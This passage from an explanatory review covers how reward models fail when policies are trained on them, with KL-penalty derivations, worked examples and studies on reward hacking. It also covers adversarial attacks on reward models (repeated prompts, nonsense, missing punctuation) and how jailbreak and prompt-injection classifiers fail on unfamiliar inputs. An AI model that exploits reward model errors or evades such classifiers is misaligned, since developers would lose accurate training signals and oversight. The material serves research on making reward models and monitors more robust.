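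The cause is uncertain. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in internet text, such as an agreeable manner, may be easier for the model to pick up. A reward model could also have learned that probable text is usually good, because this was often true in its training data. But the reward models did not rely on this rule much more when it had worked better in training, which counts against that explanation.

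Larger models generalised better to very different subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests for particular mistakes. Other training methods helped somewhat. The researchers compared seven methods on 15 of the hardest shifts. The best one found a direction in the model's activations that separated good answers from bad ones. It improved on the simple probability rule by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for standard fine-tuning and a possible maximum of about 48. Its accuracy was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

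Standard fine-tuning was the more accurate of the two when the training and test data came from the same distribution, by 94% to 86%, but the order was reversed on unfamiliar data. Swamy and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data perfectly predicted accuracy on other policies' summaries, though their shift was mild, since the task was still to judge summaries. On harder shifts, a developer who picks the reward model with the best score on familiar data may pick the one that generalises worse.

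GENIES did not test policies, so a policy trained on the same instructions might have made the same mistakes or worse ones. The models are also several years old, and people could judge all the tasks. Still, the results show that, at least for these models, training on ordinary examples does not reliably produce a judge of instruction-following. Clymer and colleagues measured only average accuracy, and they warn that a reward model used to train a policy would have to do well in the worst case too.

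## How reward models fail when a policy is trained on them

Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, so an error that was rare when developers tested the reward model can quickly become common in the policy's answers.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the reference policy gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ for the answer's score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

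$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, rearrange this formula to get $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$ and substitute it into $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

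$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_\beta$, known as the tilted policy.

Tilting multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. If the first answer scores 3 points higher, its odds improve by a factor of 20 when $\beta = 1$ and 403 when $\beta = 0.5$. Halving the penalty $\beta$ therefore squares the factor, whether or not the scores are right.

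Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a programming question. Ordinary answers have a probability of 0.900 and a true reward of 0. Good answers have a probability of 0.099 and a true reward of 1. Answers that look impressive but contain a harmful fault have a probability of 0.001 and a true reward of −1. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answers at 0 and the good ones at 1, but it scores the faulty ones at 4.

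| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Faulty | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 1$ | 0.735 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Tilted, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 2.744 | −0.488 |

At $\beta = 1$, faulty answers are 45 times as common as before, but good answers are also more common and the policy is better overall. At $\beta = 0.5$, nearly two thirds of the answers are faulty and the policy is much worse than the starting policy. A developer who watched only the mean score would think the weaker penalty had been a great success. With a reward model that scored the faulty answers correctly, the same penalty would have produced a mean true reward of 0.448.

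The best penalty for the flawed reward model is about $\beta = 1.05$, and below about 0.73 the policy does worse than with no training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off for a small neural network that learns a reward from noisy examples. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy concentrate on better answers but also magnifies the network's errors on high-scoring answers, so only some values of $\beta$ work well. A small average error on the reference policy's answers therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy.

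Ideal training ends at the tilted policy, but a real run may stop well before that. Shang and colleagues' theorem about rare errors concerns such limited training. But training would soon sample faulty answers that have a probability of one in a thousand, since a run that samples 256 answers at each step would produce one about every four steps.

### A bound on the error

Tang and colleagues proved a general limit on how wrong a reward model can be, on average, about a new policy's answers. Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the difference between an answer's score and its true reward, and let $L$ be the average of $e^2$ on the reward model's training distribution $D_{\text{old}}$. Then

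$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{new}}}[e]\,\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_{\text{new}} \,\|\, D_{\text{old}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, also measures how much two distributions differ, and is especially sensitive to answers that have become many times more common. $C$ is 1 when the distributions are the same and grows as the policy moves away.

The proof takes two steps. Let $w = D_{\text{new}}/D_{\text{old}}$ be the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. The average error on the new answers equals the average of $w \times e$ on the old ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most

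$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{old}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{old}}}[e^2]},$$

and the first square root is $C$.

In the example, the error is 5 for faulty answers and 0 for the others. If the training data came from the reference policy, $L = 0.001 \times 25 = 0.025$, and its square root is 0.158. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average of $w^2$ is about 418, so $C$ is about 20.4 and the bound is about 3.23. The actual average error is $5 \times 0.646$, also about 3.23. The bound is almost exact here because the answers the reward model overrates are the ones that became much more common. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is looser, at 0.28 compared with an actual error of 0.22.

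The reward model has not changed, but its average error was 0.005 on the reference policy's answers and is 3.23 on the trained policy's. To keep the bound at its starting value, a developer would have to make $\sqrt{L}$ about 20 times smaller. New users can add to the problem by sending different kinds of prompts, because Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a coefficient for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy.

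However, the bound is of little use for predicting when a real training run will fail. $C$ is at least $e^{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one, in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). If $K$ is 10 nats, $C$ is at least 148. Tang and colleagues assume that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average error can't exceed 1 anyway. At 10 nats, the bound therefore adds information only if $\sqrt{L}$ is below about 0.007. Developers also can't measure $L$ directly, because raters say only which answer they prefer. And if the new policy writes a kind of answer that has zero probability under the old distribution, $C$ is infinite.

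Collecting more data from the old policy may not help much either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to represent the true reward exactly. Training makes such a model as accurate as possible on the old policy's answers, even if this makes it less accurate elsewhere. The best settings for the new policy's answers may be different, so even unlimited comparisons from the old policy and unlimited reinforcement learning may not produce the best policy. In the example, training would do little to correct a simple reward model's errors on the faulty answers if the correction made it slightly less accurate on the other 99.9%.

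### When errors cost only part of the gain

Much milder errors can have a very different effect. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse best-of-$N$ selection, in which the policy writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the true reward $G$ and the score $P$ both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Then

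$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise that is independent of the scores. Picking the highest score reveals nothing about the noise, which is still zero on average, so the expected true reward of the chosen answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P_i\big] \approx \rho\,\sqrt{2 \ln N} \quad \text{for large } N.$$

The highest of 4,096 scores is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true reward, the chosen answer's true reward is only half as far above its mean, at about 1.8 standard deviations. Choosing from more answers still never makes the result worse.

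The tilted policy behaves in the same way. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with variance $s^2$, tilting raises the mean true reward by $1/\beta$ and moves the policy a distance of $K = (1+s^2)/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference. Since the correlation is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, the gain for a given distance is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \rho\,\sqrt{2K}.$$

So the noise makes each improvement cost more KL divergence, but the true reward keeps rising.

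This case differs from the faulty answers in its largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a result for each case. If errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are rare enough (the distribution is "light-tailed"), the best policy under a KL penalty has higher true quality than the reference, and a weak enough penalty can raise that quality to any level. If very large errors are not rare enough ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn an arbitrarily high penalised score with almost no improvement in true quality. The three-answer example is worse still, because its largest error falls on answers that are worse than average.

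Real reward models don't match either case exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar tested best-of-$N$ selection on short computer programs, where a program's true reward was the share of test cases it passed. When the set of possible programs was small, a simple learned verifier's selections improved until about $N = 512$ and then got worse. At $N = 2{,}048$, their average true reward was 0.10, compared with 0.83 for selections made by running the programs and 0.08 for a program chosen at random. When the set was much larger, the simple verifier's selections levelled off, while a stronger verifier's were still improving at $N = 4{,}096$.

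In another experiment, language models judged code without running it. A weaker model's selections earned 84% as much as perfect selection when it chose between 2 programs, but only 73% when it chose among 32. A stronger model's share fell from about 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. So a better judge can remain more reliable as the number of programs grows, at least up to 32.

Knowing that a reward model is imperfect isn't enough to predict how the policy's true performance will change during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns from earlier research: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Some errors, such as adding the same constant to every score, do no harm.

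### Over-optimisation curves since 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings are too expensive for thousands of tests. They trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against those, and measured the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, as in the normal case above, but fell beyond some distance.

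The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, also deteriorate when the policy moves far from the reference policy. This supports Gleave's suspicion that DPO hides the problem instead of removing it.

Gao and his coauthors varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. They proved that if the training data contain $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference, its average true reward can rise by at most

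$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ equals the gain from a perfect reward model in the normal case. The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can do no better than choose the best of those, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also proved that some choice of comparisons and reward model comes within a constant factor of this limit.

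The formula suggests how far to let a policy move. With 300,000 comparisons, moving beyond about 13 nats brings no further gain even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the limit is about 6.4 nats. Collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 3,000 would raise the ceiling by only about a quarter if every answer is relevant.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which produced up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

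The theory leaves out most of what people usually mean by generalisation. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers, and only $p$ represents how far the data carry over to other prompts. The experiments used best-of-$N$ selection and tilting, which choose among or reweight a fixed policy's answers. But a long reinforcement-learning run can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

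Reddy M and Karmakar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, on Python problems with real tests. The reward model was deliberately weak and judged programs by simple features of their text and structure, using 1,600 programs they had run. Over 400 training steps, the average score it gave rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The programs' true reward, measured by running the tests, peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the policy settled on useless programs of about 17 tokens.

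This is a vivid case of over-optimisation, but it comes from a single run. The flawed reward model also may not have caused the whole fall, because a policy that Reddy M and Karmakar trained on the real test results fell too, from a peak of 0.687 to a final 0.460.

### Measuring a verifier before and after training

A more direct way to study the shift is to measure a reward model's accuracy on both policies. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, did this with an artificial task. Each prompt contains five numbers from 1 to 10. A correct answer must contain the unbroken sequence made by doubling each number and adding 5, so the prompt 1, 2, 5, 3, 8 requires 7, 9, 15, 11, 21.

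The researchers trained GPT2-xl, an older language model, as the base policy, varying how diverse its answers were. They trained another copy of GPT2-xl on the base policy's answers as a verifier, to predict where the correct sequence first appeared, if at all. Then they trained the policy by reinforcement learning against the verifier, with a KL penalty.

When the base policy's answers varied less, new answers from that policy were easier for the verifier to judge. But the verifier was inaccurate on answers from the trained policy, because its training data covered such a narrow range. In this setting, a policy that imitated correct answers did better than the policy trained on the verifier. Setlur and colleagues attribute this result mainly to the verifier's errors.

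Higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data, as on the GENIES benchmark. This happens because less varied training data make the familiar distribution easier to learn and leave more answers outside it, which is true beyond this experiment. But the task is tiny and the models are old, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in practice.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a case in which the reward stayed reliable. They work for FuturixAI and tested the company's own 26-billion-parameter judge, which estimates the probability that a solution to a maths problem is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 problems.

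The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, while random rewards produced almost no gain. On the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the true success rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the gap between reward and truth did not grow as the policy changed.

The conditions were favourable because the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, the training was short, and every problem had a definite answer. When Agnihotri and Kapoor instead trained a policy on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start, the judge became overconfident. It estimated that the policy's solutions had an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. This failure seems to come mainly from the harder prompts, so a reward model that remains accurate as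 the policy changes may still fail when the tasks change.

### What held-out accuracy can and can't predict

Developers usually measure a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons that it ranks correctly. In the three-answer example, the flawed reward model ranks 98.9% of pairs correctly if a tester draws the answers from the reference policy and ignores pairs in which both answers are of the same kind. Its accuracy falls to 79% on pairs from the policy trained with $\beta = 1$, and to 12% with $\beta = 0.5$.

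Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. If the reward model gave faulty answers a score of 1.1 instead of 4, it would still rank them above good answers, so its accuracy would remain 98.9%. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy's mean true reward would be 0.440 instead of −0.488.

A less accurate reward model can be the better choice. For example, a model might recognise only half of the good answers and score the rest 0, but correctly score faulty answers −1. It would rank only 75% of the reference policy's pairs correctly, counting each tie as half right. Training on it with $\beta = 0.5$ would produce a mean true reward of 0.316, far higher than training on the model with 98.9% accuracy.

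*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models that were accurate on a public dataset of answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Accuracy alone did not predict how much the reward would rise. The spread of scores among the policy's own answers was a much better predictor, because training has little to reinforce if every answer gets nearly the same score. Even with a wide spread, the true reward rises only if the high scores go to good answers.

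*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, in experiments with synthetic reward models, accuracy alone can be a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. It may be an even poorer predictor when the test prompts differ from those the policy will face.

Held-out accuracy still shows whether a reward model can judge the kinds of answer in the test, and a model that fails there is unlikely to be good for training. It is also a reasonable guide to how well the model will choose among a few answers from a similar policy, as Swamy and colleagues found with summaries. For training, a developer would learn more by testing the reward model on the starting policy's answers, then retesting it with fresh labels as the policy changes.

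Even a test on the right policy can miss the errors that matter most. With $\beta = 0.5$, a faulty kind of answer with a score of 4 would make up 1% of the trained policy's output if its probability before training were about 1 in 180,000. A developer who sampled answers at random before training would have to label about 180,000 of them to expect to find one example.

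## Whether hardening a reward model improves the policy trained on it

Random sampling rarely finds the errors that a policy will later exploit, so developers need other ways to correct them. They can search for answers that the reward model misjudges and train it on them, reweight existing data, or change the training loss so that the scores depend less on irrelevant features. These methods can improve a reward model's test results without necessarily improving the policy trained on it.

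### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a remedy that needs no new labels. The developer trains the policy for a while, then retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the original answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight of a comparison is

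$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

With unlimited comparisons, reweighting would produce the best reward model of its type for the current policy's answers. With limited data, a few comparisons can carry most of the weight. In the earlier example, faulty programming answers rise from 0.1% of a policy's output to 65%. Out of 10,000 random comparisons from the original policy, only about 20 would include a faulty answer, but they would typically carry nearly 80% of the total weight. If no comparison included a faulty answer, reweighting could not correct the error.

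The researchers therefore flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same mixture of comparisons as before.

The policies still improved. On a summarisation task, a gold reward model compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. A one-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of these comparisons after ordinary training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 73.6% after training with two rounds of correction. The gain was smaller on a chat task, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy went from 66.1% to 69.5%.

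But the method also changes the KL penalty so that, after each retraining, it keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the original one. The researchers tested this change separately on the summarisation task, with one training run for each variant.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
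| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement without any change to the reward model. The main experiments don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the rest came from the weighting. These win rates measure general quality, not safety.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

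Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to attack the reward model. This adversary looks for answers that the target reward model $r_1$ scores highly but another reward model $r_2$ scores low. Its own reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

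The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to a normal policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer scoring below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The researchers set $\lambda$ well above 1, so the adversary is rewarded more for an answer that $r_2$ scores low than for one that both models score high but by different amounts.

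The attack worked on three of the strongest reward models available. Human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse in 100% of the pairs tested for the model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for the one with 70 billion and 79% for the one with 340 billion. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model did not penalise nonsense in the middle of long answers, and the largest overrated answers without punctuation.

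To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers on which $r_1$ and $r_2$ disagree most. They pair each with a normal answer, label the normal answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded.

No person has to label these pairs, but the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. In a test with a gold reward model, this assumption held for the adversary's answers, where the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70, but the correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary answers. The method also can't find an error that both reward models share.

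Bukharin and colleagues then used the hardened reward models to train policies with 8 billion parameters. These policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models, but their best quality, in the test with a gold reward model, was only slightly higher. A developer who stopped an ordinary run at the right moment would get most of the benefit. The longer period of improvement is still useful if measuring quality is expensive, because a developer who measures it rarely may not notice when the policy starts to get worse.

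There is little sign that hardening the reward model improved safety. On RewardBench, an earlier version of Malik and colleagues' reward-model benchmark, overall accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, but accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Bukharin and colleagues did not measure the policies' safety. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar to one another.

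*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. It builds each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, REFORM takes several likely next tokens from a policy trained on the raters' preferences, then chooses among them by looking for a low score from the reward model while trying to keep the text fluent. To find a bad answer that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and looks for a high score instead.

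Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search to the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work suggests that these comparisons influence the model most. If a new version of an answer makes the reward model reverse its ranking, they add the corrected comparison to the data and retrain the model.

REFORM was tested on two datasets of harmful and harmless answers, using models with 7 billion parameters. Another language model altered the test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalising harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for reward models hardened with REFORM than for ordinary ones, although capitalisation seems to have been an exception. On unaltered answers, hardening lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each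 dataset had 512 test comparisons, so these drops amount to about 3 and 9 comparisons.

Policies trained on the hardened reward model with either PPO or DPO also gave slightly less harmful answers, according to ratings by Google's Gemini model. The same was true when the hardened reward model was used to choose the best of 16 answers from an untrained policy. This is direct evidence that hardening a reward model can make a policy safer.

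### Making scores less sensitive

A developer can also make a reward model more robust without searching for its errors. An answer can get an extreme score if it produces unusually large activations in the reward model. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that training on comparisons makes the size of these activations vary too much between answers. They identify this as the main reason that reward models do worse on unfamiliar data.

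Their remedy is to penalise the reward model when its scores in a training batch don't add up to zero, which discourages extreme scores. They tested this on new prompts, on answers from new models, on both together and on data where neither was new. The penalty improved accuracy in all four cases. It also raised accuracy by more than 5% on a benchmark of difficult comparisons.

The policy trained on the more robust reward model also improved. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat assistants, was 7% higher, and its answers were 40% shorter. The shorter answers make the result more convincing, because language-model judges and many reward models tend to favour long answers, and a policy that had merely learned to exploit this preference would have written longer ones. But AlpacaEval measures helpfulness, so the result is only weak evidence about safety.

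A reward model should also give similar scores to answers that mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations included paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation and a known jailbreak added to the prompt. Of the seven reward models tested, the one that scored highest on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

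One alteration exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths questions, every correct answer put the result in a box, and every wrong answer put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the reward models' accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, apparently because they had relied partly on the format.

To make a reward model more consistent, they trained it on answers with numerical ratings and had a language model paraphrase each answer. If $s$ is the rating of answer $y$ and $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, the loss is

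$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\alpha$ set to 10, the loss penalises a gap between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase ten times as heavily as an equally large error in the rating. The table compares the accuracy of this model with that of one trained on ratings alone.

| Type of comparison | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
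|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The alterations reduced the consistent model's accuracy less than the standard model's in every category. On safety, however, the drop was smaller (5.8 points instead of 9.2) only because the consistent model was less accurate on the original text. It was also less accurate on the altered text, so a developer who measured robustness only by the drop would choose the model that was worse at judging safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on safety because the training data lacked explicit safety examples, but the data had no explicit maths or code examples either, and accuracy on altered maths and code still improved.

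They also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from a policy, and trained the policy on the chosen answers. A language model judge preferred the results from the consistent reward model in up to 59% of cases. These were overall preferences, so they don't show whether the policy became safer or whether the lower accuracy on safety comparisons did any harm.

### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

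Training on paraphrases also made the reward model more robust to other alterations, such as typing errors and irrelevant instructions. This is encouraging because no developer can list every strange answer a policy might write. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that training on paraphrases did little to protect models against active attacks.

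They studied reward models alongside models that rank search results, because both fail in the same way, by giving a bad text a higher score than a good one. Some of their attacks change letters or words, either by simple edits or by using the model's own gradients to find changes that raise the score. Other attacks insert an unrelated sentence. For most of these attacks, the matching defence adds a penalty proportional to

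$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde y$ is now a corrupted version of $y$. The penalty is zero unless the corruption raises the score.

Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect a model against the others. For example, models trained to resist word changes could still be vulnerable to inserted sentences. Combining several defences worked better, and sometimes protected a model from an attack more than training against that attack alone did. It also made the models more accurate at their normal tasks.

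The results for paraphrasing may differ because the tests were not equally hard. Wu and colleagues chose their alterations in advance, without looking for the ones that would fool a particular model. Tamber and colleagues tried 256 changes at each step for up to 512 steps and kept the most successful, so one attack could test about 131,000 versions of an answer. They warn that a model can look robust only because the attack was too weak.

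Reinforcement learning is more like this search than like a fixed list of alterations. To predict how well a reward model will hold up in training, a developer should therefore test it with a strong attack, preferably of a kind not used to harden it. Tamber and colleagues also trained policies on reward models with the combined defences, and report that these policies were better aligned and showed less over-optimisation.

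### Safety, general quality and the missing control

The table summarises the effects of the six remedies. A dash means that the main results include no separate measure.

| Remedy | Reward-model robustness | Policy quality | Policy safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | More accurate on the current policy's outputs in a toy problem | Win rate on summaries up from 62.9% to 73.6% | — |
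| Adv-RM | Attack fails after two rounds of hardening | Slightly higher peak, later decline | — |
| REFORM | Smaller average loss of accuracy on altered answers | Similar readability, mixed effects on variety | Slightly less harmful answers |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | More accurate on new prompts and on answers from new models | 7% higher win rate with 40% shorter answers | — |
| Paraphrase penalty | Smaller loss on altered text, but lower accuracy on safety | Preferred in up to 59% of cases | — |
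| Combined adversarial training | Resists more kinds of attack | Less over-optimisation | — |

Five of the six cells for policy safety are empty. Fairly good evidence from several methods and research groups shows that more robust reward models improve the policy's general quality. But much of that improvement comes from removing reward model errors such as a preference for long answers or nonsense. A policy that exploits these errors is less useful but not necessarily dangerous. To show a gain in safety, researchers would have to test whether the policy became less likely to deceive people or help them do harm.

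Language models judged the policies in most of these experiments, which weakens the measures of quality. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, but Llama 405B, a much larger language model, judged only 24% successful. Some of the difference may come from a stricter rule for Llama, which had to prefer the same answer when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. Still, a judge that misses so many bad answers could also miss them in a trained policy's output.

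None of the main comparisons tests whether the same effort would have done more good if applied to the policy. A fair control for Adv-RM would train the policy directly on the adversarial pairs with DPO and use the extra 448 GPU-hours for policy training. Researchers could also train the policy directly on REFORM's corrected comparisons. The question matters less for the sum-to-zero penalty, which needs no new data and should add almost no computation.

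The closest comparison among the six is the new KL penalty in the off-policy experiments, which improved the policy considerably without changing the reward model. But the penalty changed the training method and was not an equal amount of work on the policy. For safety, the ARES experiments did include a policy-only repair, which achieved more than half of the improvement from repairing both models.

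## How misuse classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what helps

The inputs to a misuse classifier change mainly because users do something new, such as pasting in a whole codebase, approaching a harmful subject over many messages, or copying a jailbreak from the internet. Training pushes a policy towards outputs that its reward model misjudges, but not towards those that a misuse classifier misjudges, unless the developer also trains on the classifier's verdicts.

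### Tests that flatter the classifier

Developers usually test a classifier on new examples from the same datasets as its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this overstates performance on other data, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some prompts were harmless, and others contained harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email.

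Fomin trained activation probes on these prompts and measured their AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from familiar datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

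The probes had probably learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so any feature that identified the dataset also predicted the label. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the patterns in the activations that best identified each dataset. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.7 points. Removing the patterns gave the worst result, a loss of 1.75 points, which suggests that they overlap with the patterns that indicate harm.

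The AUC of 0.912 may exaggerate how much worse the probes ranked unfamiliar prompts, because it combines scores from separately trained probes that may not share a scale. But the probes also did badly at a fixed threshold, which a company has to choose before new inputs arrive. One probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't, so unfamiliar inputs can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

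### Short attacks in long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses on its Gemini models. Such requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The researchers trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts, then tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

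A probe can score every token in a prompt, so it needs a way to pool these scores into one. The simplest is to average them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

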